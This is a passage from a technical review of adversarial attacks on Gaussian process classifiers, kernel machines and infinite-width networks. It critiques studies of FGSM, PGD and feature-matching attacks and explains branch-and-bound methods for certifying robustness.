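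It also isn't clear how they scored refusals. According to the caption, a refusal counts as correct, but the rule lowered the score twice on PDF malware, which would then be impossible. If a refusal counted as an error, the rule could never raise the score. Leaving refused inputs out of the calculation is one method that would let the score rise or fall. A GPC could then improve its score by refusing most of the inputs it would have misclassified, even if it also refused many ordinary ones.

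### Does learning make a Gaussian process vulnerable?

Grosse, Smith and Backes claim that learning makes a Gaussian process vulnerable. They base this claim on a theorem about the classifier described earlier, which assigns a class only inside a small ball around each training example. According to the theorem, if the kernel matrix is not the identity, the Gaussian process may assign classes outside the balls.

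The proof uses the input with the largest output among those outside all the balls. If that output passes the threshold, the Gaussian process classifies an input outside the balls. If it doesn't, the Gaussian process is still safe, as stated in the proof. The theorem is therefore weaker than the claim in the paper's conclusion, because it allows a safe classifier whose kernel matrix isn't the identity.

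Classifying outside the balls isn't necessarily a weakness, as a small example shows. The inputs have a single feature, and the kernel falls linearly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. (The theorem needs a kernel that reaches zero, which the RBF kernel never does.) Two training examples of class +1 are at 0 and 0.8. The classifier assigns a class only if the output of Gaussian process regression is above 0.7 or below −0.7, so each ball has a radius of 0.3. The kernel value between the examples is 0.2, so the kernel matrix is not the identity, and each example has a weight of 1/1.2 = 0.83. At 0.4, which is midway between the examples and outside both balls, both kernel values are 0.6 and the output is 2 × 0.6 × 0.83 = 1.0. The classifier therefore assigns +1, the class of both examples.

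The Gaussian process generalizes by assigning class +1 to an input outside both balls. An adversarial example exists there only if the true class of some input between 0 and 0.8 is −1. That depends on the data, so it can't be determined from the kernel or the theorem.

A kernel matrix equal to the identity doesn't guarantee safety either. With the second example at 1.5 and a threshold of 0.4, the balls have radius 0.6. The kernel value between the examples is now zero, so the matrix is the identity, but an input at 0.75 has a kernel value of 0.25 with each example. The output there is 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the Gaussian process again assigns a class outside the balls. The safe construction needs the stronger condition that no possible input is similar to two examples. The kernel matrix can't establish this because it contains only kernel values between training examples.

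### The RBF kernel and Euclidean attacks

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that an RBF kernel is weakest against L2 attacks because the kernel uses Euclidean distance. The formula for k(x + δ, xᵢ) supports only part of this. The Euclidean length of δ appears in a factor that is the same for every training example, so that factor can't change the decision. The direction of δ can change it, and which directions do so depends on where the training examples lie.

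Suppose that 100 of the 784 pixels account equally for almost all of the difference between two digits. An FGSM step of 0.1 changes all 784 pixels and has a Euclidean length of 2.8. An L2 attack can make the same useful change to the 100 pixels with a length of 1.0, because it leaves the other pixels unchanged. It therefore looks much stronger when measured by Euclidean length, but it would have the same advantage against a classifier without a kernel.

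The kernel affects how much the wasted changes shrink the latent mean. In this example, changing the other 684 pixels multiplies the latent mean by 0.03 at a lengthscale of 1 and by 0.95 at a lengthscale of 8. Neither factor changes the predicted class, but at the shorter lengthscale FGSM produces a much less confident mistake than the L2 attack, so a GPC that refuses inputs with a latent mean near zero might refuse this one.

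The experiments don't support the conjecture very well. If Euclidean distance in the kernel caused the weakness to L2 attacks, GPCs with long lengthscales should share it, but Grosse, Smith and Backes found that they held up better against these attacks. No experiment described here changes only the kernel's distance measure. A study could do this by training one GPC with Euclidean distance and another with the sum of absolute differences, matching their accuracy, and giving both attacks the same Euclidean length.

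### The 2026 study of kernel machines

Yadav and colleagues asked whether kernel machines are more robust than neural networks even without special training. A kernel machine's output, like the latent mean of a GPC, is a weighted sum of kernel values. They trained kernel machines using kernel ridge regression (which fits the labels by least squares), kernel logistic regression (which uses the logistic link) and support vector machines. The main data sets were pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST) and handwritten digits (QMNIST), each with ten classes. They also ran smaller tests on house numbers, colour photographs and three tables of personal, banking and website data.

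The kernels come from the Matérn family, whose parameter ν controls smoothness. At ν = 1/2 the kernel is the Laplacian, exp(−‖x − x′‖/ℓ), which has a sharp peak at each training example. As ν grows, it approaches the RBF kernel. For each combination of kernel and training method, Yadav and colleagues chose the settings with the highest accuracy on unmodified validation data, then attacked the resulting model with PGD and AutoPGD.

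The following table gives robust accuracy on KMNIST, the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The attack can change each pixel by at most 40/255, or about 0.16 (the L-infinity budget). Adversarial training includes attacked images in the network's training data.

| Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kernel logistic regression, RBF | 73.4 |
| Kernel logistic regression, Laplacian | 12.5 |
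| Kernel ridge regression, RBF | 12.5 |
| Support vector machine, RBF | 16.2 or 3.9 |
| Support vector machine, Laplacian | 11.4 |
| Small convolutional network (LeNet), adversarially trained | 28.0 |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1 |
| LeNet, ordinary training | 4.1 |
| WideResNet, a much larger convolutional network, ordinary training | 0.05 |

Kernel logistic regression with an RBF kernel does far better than every other model. Most of the other kernel machines do worse than the adversarially trained networks. For the support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the paper reports 16.2% in its text but 3.9% in its appendix.

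Networks with ordinary training are sometimes more robust than kernel machines, although Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are consistently more robust. On KMNIST at 8/255, LeNet keeps 87.3% accuracy and WideResNet 95.0%, compared with 85.1% for Laplacian kernel logistic regression and 83.0% for the support vector machine with an RBF kernel. On FashionMNIST at the same budget, the kernel machines are well ahead, with 72.3% for kernel logistic regression with an RBF kernel and 26.9% for LeNet. Results on non-image data are also mixed. At the smallest budget for detecting phishing websites, kernel ridge regression did worse than a network (31.1% against 42.0%), and on the personal data both kernel methods did worse at every budget.

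The figure of 73.4% needs an independent check. Yadav and colleagues compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries, for this model on FashionMNIST and QMNIST, but they don't report this comparison for KMNIST. Both attacks also use the cross-entropy loss, which can make them miss adversarial examples if the model's scores are large. Once the winning score leads by more than about 17, single-precision arithmetic rounds that class's probability to 1, and PGD loses the part of the gradient that would lower the winning score. The check should repeat the attack with the difference between the two highest scores as the loss, and also search along straight lines towards training images of other classes.

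Some of the advantage may well be real. Yadav and colleagues also searched for the smallest L-infinity budget that fools each model on individual images. For the median KMNIST image, fooling kernel logistic regression took nearly twice the budget needed for the adversarially trained networks. But this measurement also relies on AutoPGD, so it has the same possible blind spot. Kernel logistic regression is also somewhat less accurate on unmodified images, scoring 87.0% on FashionMNIST compared with 90.5% for LeNet.

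### Smoothness, lengthscale and ridge penalty

In separate experiments with kernel ridge regression, Yadav and colleagues varied one setting at a time. Raising ν, which makes the kernel smoother, lowered robust accuracy on house numbers, KMNIST and QMNIST but had no clear effect on FashionMNIST. They kept the lengthscale fixed, but kernels with the same lengthscale can differ in reach. At a distance of three lengthscales, the Laplacian kernel has fallen to 5% of its maximum and the RBF kernel to 1%, so the drops in accuracy could come from the added smoothness, the change in reach or both.

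The effect of smoothness also depends on the training method. With logistic regression, the RBF kernel is more robust than the rougher kernel on KMNIST, by 73.4% to 12.5%. An experiment with least squares is therefore not a good reason to choose a rough kernel for a GPC.

With the Laplacian kernel, short lengthscales often did better against strong attacks, although they could be less accurate on unmodified images. With the RBF kernel, the effect of the lengthscale was less regular and differed between data sets. The claim in the paper's summary that a shorter lengthscale increases robustness is therefore stronger than its results.

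The ridge penalty λ discourages large weights. Small and moderate values had little effect in tests with the Laplacian kernel. Large values improved robustness to strong attacks on the three main data sets but reduced ordinary accuracy. They gave no consistent benefit on house numbers.

Many GPCs have one lengthscale per feature, so the model can learn which features matter. Yadav and colleagues tested a more general version of this idea, a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly rescales the input space in the directions where its output is most sensitive. On images of house numbers, it raised the accuracy of an RBF kernel without an attack from 62.6% to 82.5%. Under an attack with a budget of 8/255, though, the rescaled model's accuracy was 21.3%, compared with 34.4% for the original kernel. One possible reason is that stretching the sensitive directions makes a small change in them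 count as a large distance. If so, learned lengthscales could make a GPC vulnerable to small changes in the features it relies on most, but none of these studies tested that.

### Random features and misleading gradients

Kernel machines become slow on large data sets, so people often replace the kernel with a sum of random waves. The frequencies of these waves follow a normal distribution for an RBF kernel and a Cauchy distribution for the Laplacian kernel. The Cauchy distribution produces some extremely high frequencies. Waves at those frequencies rise and fall over tiny distances, so the exact gradient at a point is a poor guide to the classifier's output one attack step away.

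The result is strong gradient masking. On KMNIST, Yadav and colleagues tested a Laplacian model with 50,000 random features and cross-entropy training:

| L-infinity budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 87.2 | 77.1 |
| 8/255 | 84.6 | 30.1 |
| 20/255 | 81.1 | 8.6 |
| 40/255 | 71.2 | 8.1 |

Tested with PGD alone, the model would have appeared to be among the most robust in the study. SPSA does better because it compares outputs a short distance apart, which partly averages out the fastest waves. With random features for an RBF kernel, PGD was the stronger attack, as expected. Random waves can also be used to speed up a GPC, and PGD is likely to overstate its robustness in the same way if the kernel is Laplacian or similarly rough.

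### What carries over to a GPC

Kernel ridge regression computes

f(x*) = k*ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

where y is the vector of labels. This is the mean of Gaussian process regression with noise variance λ. Results for ridge regression therefore apply most directly to classifiers that treat labels as numbers and run exact regression on them. A standard GPC uses a link function and has different weights, as the attacks on the latent mean showed for contradictory training examples.

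Kernel logistic regression with a penalty is much closer. For two classes it minimizes

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + (λ/2)‖f‖²

The Laplace approximation finds its mode by minimizing the same sum plus ½fᵀK⁻¹f, where f is the vector of latent values at the training inputs. If the kernel in the logistic regression has a signal variance of 1, the two penalties are equal when λ = 1/s². The two-point classifier, with s² = 25, therefore classifies every input the same way as kernel logistic regression with λ = 0.04, and the two have the same adversarial examples.

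The match is less exact for the models that Yadav and colleagues trained. They report searching only the lengthscale and learning rate for ordinary kernel logistic regression. If they limited overfitting by stopping early instead of using a penalty, the trained model may not match a GPC, whatever its signal variance. Their models also have ten classes, and a GPC's decision can depend on the latent variances when there are more than two classes. They chose lengthscales by accuracy, whereas GPC users normally maximize the marginal likelihood, which may give a different lengthscale and so a different classifier.

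None of these kernel machines has a latent variance, so the study provides no evidence on whether a GPC would detect the attacks, reject the inputs or misclassify them with high confidence. Yadav and colleagues leave the confidence of kernel machines on adversarial examples to future work.

### Where the two studies agree and clash on lengthscale

The studies agree that short lengthscales can help against large L-infinity changes. Grosse, Smith and Backes found this for FGSM on GPCs with an RBF kernel, and Yadav and colleagues found it for PGD on ridge regression with a Laplacian kernel.

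The two studies' findings on optimized attacks conflict. Grosse, Smith and Backes found that these attacks tend to fool classifiers with short lengthscales. Yadav and colleagues found that with a Laplacian kernel, classifiers with short lengthscales often resisted 100-step PGD, also an optimized attack, better than those with longer ones. With the RBF kernel, the only one both studies used, Yadav and colleagues found no regular pattern in either direction.

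Several differences between the studies could explain their conflicting findings. The 2021 attacks were generated on other models, while the 2026 attacks used the target's own gradient. The 2021 finding about optimized attacks also mainly concerns the L2 norm. One study uses two classes and 500 to 1,500 training examples, and the other uses ten classes and far larger data sets.

Part of the apparent robustness at short lengthscales may also be a failure to find adversarial examples, because a gradient attack can move away from the boundary. Han and Rubinstein saw this happen on the less smooth of their two support vector machines. Transfer attacks don't follow the GPC's gradient, so they avoid this failure, which may be why they did better against short lengthscales in 2021.

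Defenders therefore have no good reason yet to choose a lengthscale for robustness, especially since the lengthscale also affects how easily an attacker can extract the training data or the lengthscale itself. To test whether it affects robustness, researchers could train the same GPC on the same data at five or more lengthscales, then attack each version with PGD, a transferred L2 attack and the straight-line search, all with the same L2 budget. If short lengthscales resist PGD but not the straight-line search, PGD is missing adversarial examples that exist within the budget.

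## Attacks on Gaussian processes built from neural networks

An RBF kernel compares images pixel by pixel, which is a poor way to tell whether they show the same thing. Neural networks can supply a better kernel in two ways. A GP hybrid network passes an image through a neural network and applies a Gaussian process to the resulting features. In the infinite-width limit, a network with random weights becomes a Gaussian process. Both kinds of model have often resisted simple gradient attacks better than ordinary networks. However, some of those attacks probably failed because they suited the model badly, and none of the experiments described here included an attack aimed at the latent variance.

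### Distance between features

Write h(x) for the features that the network computes from image x. The latent mean and variance depend on the image only through h(x), so the chain rule gives their gradients:

∇ₓμ = J(x)ᵀ ∇ₕμ and ∇ₓv = J(x)ᵀ ∇ₕv

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each feature with respect to each pixel. The gradients ∇ₕμ and ∇ₕv are those derived earlier for an ordinary GPC, with features in place of inputs. Every attack on the latent mean or variance therefore applies here too, and standard software can compute both the Jacobian and these gradients.

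A neural network can reduce the change an attack needs, as the two-point classifier shows. Suppose the classifier's two inputs are now features that a network computes from three inputs as h(u) = (u₁ + 10u₃, u₂). The input (0.5, 0.5, 0) has features (0.5, 0.5), so its latent mean is still 1.24 and its variance 13.7. The network multiplies the third input by 10, so the gradient of the mean is now (2.07, −0.62, 20.7). Lowering that input by 0.1 moves the features to the mirror point (−0.5, 0.5), and the predicted class becomes −1 with the same variance and confidence. Without the network, reaching the mirror point required a change ten times as large.

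A large change to the input can also leave the network's features unchanged. The input (10.5, 0.5, −1) is about 10 units from the original but has exactly the same features, so its latent variance is also 13.7. An RBF kernel applied directly to the inputs would give a variance of almost 25. In a hybrid network, a low variance therefore means only that the features are close to those of the training data, and many different images can share the same features. If a network reduces a colour photograph of 3,072 numbers to 50 features, there are at least 3,022 independent directions in which a small change to the image barely affects the features.

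### The 2017 experiments on hybrid networks

Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) trained a convolutional network and a Gaussian process together in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*. The Gaussian process has an RBF kernel and one latent function per class, and the models they attacked used 100 inducing points. Its link function, the robustmax, gives probability 0.999 to the class with the highest latent value and divides the remaining 0.001 among the other nine classes. The model averages these probabilities over the latent distribution.

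On unmodified handwritten digits (MNIST), the hybrid was 99.3% accurate, and an ordinary network with the same convolutional layers was 99.0% accurate. On small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), a different pair of models scored about 78% and 77%.

FGSM raised the hybrid's error on digits much more slowly than the ordinary network's. But examples computed on the ordinary network raised the hybrid's error more than examples computed on the hybrid itself, a sign that the hybrid's gradient was misleading. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that FGSM moved the digits away from their own class without moving them towards another, as happens with the two-point classifier at (2, 0). On the transferred examples, the hybrid's error was about the same as a deeper ordinary network's.

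The hybrid did better on uncertainty. As the transferred changes grew, the entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly they spread over the classes, rose towards the maximum of ln 10 ≈ 2.3. However, this result covers only attacks that aren't designed to keep the entropy low.

FGSM worked much better on photographs. Even small changes sharply raised both models' error, although the hybrid's rose less. Adversarial examples made for one model rarely worked on the other.

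Bradshaw and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on 1,000 images from each data set:

| Result | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks on the ordinary network | 0 | 0 |
| Failed attacks on the hybrid | 381 | 207 |
| Hybrid's error on the ordinary network's examples | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary network's error on the hybrid's successful examples | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Successful attacks on the hybrid needed longer changes to the image, by an average of 0.529 for digits (pixel values from −1 to 1) and 0.071 for photographs (pixel values from 0 to 1).

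The failures are weak evidence of robustness. The attack needs a score for each class, which the robustmax doesn't provide, so Bradshaw and colleagues calculated the score differences that would give the same probabilities under an ordinary softmax link. With the robustmax settings above, these differences cannot exceed ln(0.999 / 0.000111) = 9.1. Where one class is almost certain to have the highest latent value, the difference stays close to 9.1 when the image changes slightly, so its gradient is almost zero. Bradshaw and colleagues also used the attack's default settings and warn that tuning might make it more effective. A better test would attack the difference between the latent means, which has no such limit.

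The robustmax also affects comparisons of log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, because it keeps the hybrid's log likelihood from falling below −9.1 on any image. On a different set of handwritten digits, without an attack, the hybrid averaged −2.8 and the ordinary network −9.6, both worse than the −2.3 of a uniform guess. Some of the hybrid's advantage comes from this lower limit, which can also favor it when log likelihoods are compared under attack.

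### Copying the features of another image

The L2 attack stops soon after it crosses the decision boundary. On the successful digit examples, the hybrid still gave the correct class a probability of about 0.44 (a geometric mean), so it wasn't confident in its mistakes. An attacker who wants a confident mistake can choose a training image t from another class, one that the hybrid classifies confidently and with low variance, and solve

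minimize ‖h(x + δ) − h(t)‖² within the perturbation budget

If the features match exactly, the hybrid gives the altered image the same latent means, variances and probabilities as t. Any refusal rule based only on those values then accepts the altered image if it accepts t. The gradient, 2J(x + δ)ᵀ(h(x + δ) − h(t)), contains no kernel values, so a small kernel value can't make it underflow. When the gradient is nonzero, a small enough step against it reduces the distance to the chosen features. The search can still get stuck because the network is nonlinear.

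Whether a small enough change exists depends on how strongly the network amplifies changes to its input. Bradshaw and colleagues did not run this attack or the HCLU attack, so their results leave open whether the hybrid's uncertainty survives an attacker who knows about it.

### How a wide network becomes a Gaussian process

Consider a network with one hidden layer of H units. Its output is a sum of H terms, each an output weight times the activation of one unit. If all the weights are random and independent, and the variance of the output weights shrinks as 1/H, the central limit theorem makes the output Gaussian as H grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs, so the limit is a Gaussian process. Its kernel is

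k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(a(x)) φ(a(x′))]

where a(x) is the input to a hidden unit, φ is the activation function, and σ_b² and σ_w² are the variances of the biases and the scaled weights. For a deeper network, the calculation goes layer by layer. In a convolutional network, the number of channels, meaning filters per layer, goes to infinity.

For the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the expectation has a closed form. If a(x) and a(x′) have variances A and B, and the cosine of θ is their correlation, it equals

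√(AB) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

With this kernel and no biases, doubling every pixel value doubles both the latent mean and the latent standard deviation. A classifier that uses Φ(μ/√v) as its probability, without adding 1 to the variance, is therefore equally confident however much the input is scaled up. A defence that relies on probabilities returning to one half far from the data, as they do with an RBF kernel, would fail here.

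### Attacking the infinite convolutional network

Waegemans (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Processes*, applied FGSM to the Gaussian process limit of a network with seven convolutional layers and a final fully connected layer. The classifier runs exact regression on labels of −1 and +1, so training uses no link function. The class probability is the probability that the latent value is positive. For ten classes, Waegemans calculated one such probability per class and rescaled them to add up to one.

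The comparison models are finite versions of the same network with 16 to 128 channels, an older convolutional network (LeNet) and logistic regression. On handwritten 3s and 8s, the Gaussian process was 99.8% accurate before the attack. The following table gives accuracies under attack, in percent, and the number of test images, out of 1,984, for which the computed gradient was exactly zero. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

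| Model | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.4 | Zero gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | above 90 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 16 channels | 81.2 | 37.7 | 714 |
| 32 channels | above 90 | 25.7 | 417 |
| 64 channels | 54.0 | near 0 | 0 |
| LeNet | 38.2 | near 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 29.2 | near 0 | 0 |

FGSM leaves an image unchanged when its gradient is zero, so it overstates the robustness of the networks with 16 and 32 channels, which look the most robust at ε = 0.4. These networks were so confident that their probabilities had saturated, which made some gradients zero. The 16-channel network had zero gradients on 714 images. If it classified all of them correctly, its accuracy on the others at ε = 0.1 was about 71%. The Gaussian process had a zero gradient on only one image, so zero gradients don't explain its result.

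The Gaussian process did best on all ten digits. At ε = 0.1 it kept more than 80% accuracy, while every other model trained on the same data fell below 60%. The comparison used a reduced training set because exact regression is slow. When Waegemans trained the finite networks on the full set, the gap narrowed, and above ε = 0.2 two of the three networks were more accurate than the Gaussian process.

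However, FGSM takes only one step. Waegemans chose it because the same gradient can be used for every ε, and computing gradients took roughly 50 times as long for the Gaussian process as for the 128-channel network. An attacker with enough time could still use PGD, which might close the gap. The thesis also tests each model only on examples computed from that model's own gradient, so it has no transfer results that could reveal a misleading gradient.

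### From an infinite network to a finite one

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, did test transfer, using a different infinite-width kernel. The neural tangent kernel Θ describes how a very wide network changes when gradient descent trains it in small steps. After training to convergence, the network's average output over random starting weights is

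f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

where X contains the training inputs and y their labels. This is also the latent mean of Gaussian process regression with kernel Θ and no noise. An attacker who knows the architecture and the training data can differentiate it without access to the trained weights.

Tsilivis and Kempe used this formula to compute FGSM examples and applied them to wide two-layer networks trained on digits or on photographs of cars and planes. The kernel's gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the networks'. By the end of training on cars and planes, the examples computed from the kernel reduced the networks' accuracy to 0%, as did examples computed from the networks themselves. The networks' outputs stay close to the kernel's in this setting, so the kernel classifier is very probably just as fragile on those images. The result requires wide networks and low learning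 rates, because in many practical networks the kernel changes substantially during training.

They also split f into one part per eigenvector of Θ(X, X). Parts with large eigenvalues tended to resist attack, while many with small eigenvalues helped accuracy but were easy to manipulate. In Gaussian process regression, adding noise variance σ² replaces each factor 1/λ with 1/(λ + σ²), which mainly shrinks the parts with small eigenvalues. This shrinkage could be why large ridge penalties improved robustness in the study by Yadav and colleagues. But keeping only the robust parts did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

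### When the expected gradient vanishes

A theorem in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) seems to point the other way. The paper starts from the idea that real data fill only a small part of the input space. Training data on a surface fix a network's outputs there but do little to constrain its slope in directions perpendicular to the surface. For any infinitely wide network that fits the data with perpendicular slope g, another fits them equally well with slope −g. These slopes can cancel in a Bayesian average if it gives the two networks equal weight.

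They prove the cancellation for a Gaussian process when the data and the attacked input lie in the same linear subspace. The proof covers kernels that depend on the inner product of their inputs, and a class of kernels that depend on the difference between inputs, which includes the RBF kernel. For the RBF kernel, the gradient of the latent mean is a weighted sum of the vectors xᵢ − x from the attacked input x to the data points xᵢ. These vectors all lie in the subspace, so the gradient has no component perpendicular to it.

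In the two-point classifier, the training data lie on the horizontal axis. At (0.5, 0), the gradient of the latent mean is (2.35, 0), consistent with the theorem. At (0.5, 0.5), off the axis, the gradient's second entry is −0.62.

The theorem for classification assumes the exact posterior. For an RBF kernel, the same argument works with Laplace or expectation propagation, because the latent mean is still a weighted sum of kernel values. With a sparse approximation, the inducing points must also lie in the subspace. The RBF kernel gives a stronger result than the theorem, because moving an input any distance perpendicular to the subspace multiplies all its kernel values by the same positive number, so the latent mean can't change sign.

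This protection covers only changes perpendicular to the data subspace. For example, if some corner pixels are black in every training image, an attacker can't change the two-class decision on such an image by altering only those pixels. The theorem doesn't limit the damage an attacker can do through the pixels that vary. The gradient within the subspace disappears only if the classifier also has zero loss everywhere on the data surface, which Bortolussi and colleagues obtain in the limit of unlimited data. Real images, if they lie on a surface at all, lie on a curved one. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that the cancellation should still hold roughly when only nearby training points matter, but they don't prove it.

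The theorem applies to Bayesian neural networks only at infinite width and with the exact posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues tested how closely finite networks approach this limit, using a regression problem whose data lie on a line in the plane. On the line, the average slope perpendicular to it was zero for the Gaussian process, between 0.01 and 0.05 for Bayesian networks with 512 hidden units, depending on the assumed noise, and 0.12 for an ordinary network. The Bayesian networks were trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method. The slopes along the line were between 1.2 and 1.5.

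They then attacked neural networks, but not Gaussian processes, on images of digits with ε = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack failed.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 |
| Bayesian, variational | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 |
| Bayesian, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 |

The ranking fits the theory, since sampling approximates the posterior better than the variational method does. It could also reflect gradients too small or noisy for the attack to follow. Bortolussi and colleagues found that ZOO, a query-based attack, was also less effective on the Bayesian networks. But ZOO, like SPSA, relies on differences in output, so a vanishing gradient can make it fail too.

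### A random draw and an average

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, prove that networks with random weights have adversarial examples. They fix an input x of length √d, where d is the number of features, and draw Gaussian weights. As d grows, the probability that one step along the gradient flips the sign of the output approaches 1, and the step becomes negligible relative to the length of x. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs does not limit the network's width, and they say that it also covers Gaussian processes.

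The output is typically around 1, and so is the length of its gradient, because the small slopes along the d input dimensions add up. A step of moderate length is therefore enough to change the output's sign. This step is short relative to the input, which has length √d, or 28 for an image of 784 pixels. The difficult part of the proof is handling the gradient's dependence on the same random weights as the output.

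A similar estimate works for a random function drawn from a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel of lengthscale ℓ. In d dimensions, the function's values have standard deviation s and its slope in each direction has standard deviation s/ℓ, so its gradient has length about s√d/ℓ. Dividing s by this length gives a rough distance to the boundary of ℓ/√d. With 784 pixels and a lengthscale of 8, that distance is only 0.29.

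This result doesn't contradict the vanishing-gradient theorem, because the two concern different functions. A draw from the prior is one random function, unaffected by training data. A GPC predicts by averaging over the posterior, which contains all the functions compatible with the data, weighted by their probability. The average over the prior is zero everywhere, so it has no gradient, even though almost every draw has a steep one.

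The two-point classifier also shows the difference after training. At (0.5, 0), the latent mean has zero vertical slope. The training data contain no information about the latent function's vertical slope there, so the slope of a function drawn from the posterior still has its prior standard deviation of s/ℓ = 5. An attacker who knows which function was drawn can exploit its slope, but the same step moves about half of the other draws the opposite way, so it achieves nothing against the average.

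Approximating the average with a few samples leaves some of this weakness. With 50 draws, the remaining vertical slope has a standard deviation of 5/√50 = 0.71. Across 700 perpendicular directions, slopes of that size combine into a gradient of length about 19, which an attacker who knows the draws can follow. The closed formula for a GPC's latent mean has no sampling error, but it doesn't remove the gradient within the data's subspace. The fragile classifiers that Tsilivis and Kempe studied are averages of this kind.

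## Computing the worst case near an input and comparing inference methods

A search that finds no adversarial example may have missed one. To rule them out, a tester has to prove that the classifier makes the same decision everywhere in a region, which means bounding its output over the whole region. Blaas, Patanè and colleagues (2020) showed how to do this for a GPC in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, and Patanè and colleagues extended the method to regression and more kernels. The method takes seconds when only a few features can change, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of those features. In both papers, class probabilities varied less near an input with expectation propagation (EP) than with the Laplace approximation, but this doesn't show that EP leaves fewer adversarial examples.

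### The highest and lowest probability in a region

An L-infinity budget of γ means each feature of an input x can change by at most γ, which defines a box T around x. The tester wants π_min, the lowest probability of class +1 anywhere in T, and π_max, the highest. If the GPC assigns x to class +1 and π_min is above one half, T contains no adversarial example. The difference δ = π_max − π_min measures how much the probability can vary within T, even if the decision never changes.

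No general method finds π_min exactly, because the class probability can have many local minima. Blaas and colleagues therefore compute upper and lower bounds on π_min. The upper bound is easy, since the probability at any point in the box is at least π_min. Most of the work goes into computing the lower bound, which must hold at every point in the box.

For a two-class decision, a positive lower bound on the latent mean over the box is enough to prove that the classifier predicts class +1 throughout it. Bounding the class probability also requires bounds on the latent variance.

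### Bounding the latent mean and variance

Blaas and colleagues bound the mean with a technique from *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019). The technique replaces each kernel value with straight lines above and below it. For an RBF kernel, the value s²e^(−z/2ℓ²) is a convex function of the squared distance z, so any tangent to the curve lies below it. The chord joining the curve's values at the smallest and largest z in the box lies above the curve between those two points.

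The latent mean is Σᵢ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ). Replacing each kernel term with its tangent where the weight wᵢ is positive, and with its chord where wᵢ is negative, gives a lower bound. This bound is a quadratic function in which no two features interact, so it can be minimized one feature at a time. Swapping the tangents and chords gives the upper bound.

The variance is s² minus k*ᵀ(K + W⁻¹)⁻¹k*, a convex (bowl-shaped) quadratic expression in the kernel values k*. Minimizing this expression over the permitted range gives an upper bound on the variance. This is a convex quadratic program, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. A lower bound requires maximizing the expression over the same range. Many corners of the range can be local maxima, and finding the highest is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

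Blaas and colleagues settle for a lower bound on the variance. They project the kernel values onto the eigenvectors of the matrix, which turns the quadratic expression into a sum of separate squares. They then find the range of each projected value and replace its square with a chord over that range. This gives a linear program, which standard software can solve.

### From latent bounds to a class probability

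If the lower bound on the mean is positive, the lowest probability comes from combining it with the highest variance, which pulls the probability towards one half. If the bound is negative, the lowest probability comes from combining it with the lowest variance. With the probit link, the tester puts the mean bound and the chosen variance into the closed-form formula for the class probability. Patanè and colleagues also derive analytic bounds for the logistic link.

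The 2020 paper also gives a method for any continuous link function that never decreases. It cuts the latent axis into N intervals and bounds each interval's contribution separately:

- For an interval from a to b, use σ(a), the lowest value of the link function there.
- Multiply it by the smallest probability that any Gaussian within the mean and variance bounds gives to the interval. This Gaussian's mean is as far as possible from the interval's midpoint, and its variance is at one end of the permitted range.
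- Add up the products.

The sum is a valid lower bound, but it can be loose because each interval uses its own worst-case Gaussian, while the GPC has only one Gaussian at any given input. The looseness disappears as the box shrinks. The paper's convergence proof uses about 2/ε intervals for a tolerance of ε, or 100 intervals for a tolerance of 0.02.

### Splitting the box

If the bounds for the whole box are too far apart, smaller boxes give tighter ones. The procedure is called branch and bound. To find π_min with a tolerance of ε:

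1. Put the whole region on a list.
2. Take the box with the lowest lower bound off the list.
3. Recompute its lower bound, and evaluate the GPC at some points inside it. Blaas and colleagues use the four points where their bounding calculations put the extremes of the mean and variance.
4. If the lower bound and the lowest probability found in the box differ by more than ε, cut the box in two and add both halves to the list.
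5. Update the overall bounds. Stop when they are within ε of each other, and otherwise return to step 2.

A box can't contain the minimum if its lower bound is above a probability already found elsewhere. The procedure always works on the box with the lowest lower bound, so it never processes a box that has been ruled out this way.

Blaas and colleagues prove that the procedure stops after finitely many splits for any ε above zero. The proof assumes that the latent mean and variance are Lipschitz continuous in the region, meaning that their steepness is limited, and that the bounds on them tighten as the boxes shrink, as tangents and chords do. Every box below a certain side length then has bounds within ε of each other. The theorem covers any Gaussian approximation of the posterior, including Laplace and EP, but it doesn't give the number of boxes needed.

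The bounds are valid after every step, so a tester can stop early. If the lower bound on the probability of class +1 is above one half, the classifier is proven to predict class +1 everywhere in the region. If x belongs to class +1, any point in the region where that probability is below one half is an adversarial example.

If the probabilities are very close to one half, as they were for the 2017 GPC trained on handwritten 3s and 8s, a fixed tolerance on the probability may be too coarse to show whether the predicted class can change. For such a classifier, the tester should bound the latent mean directly and check only its sign.

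### One split by hand

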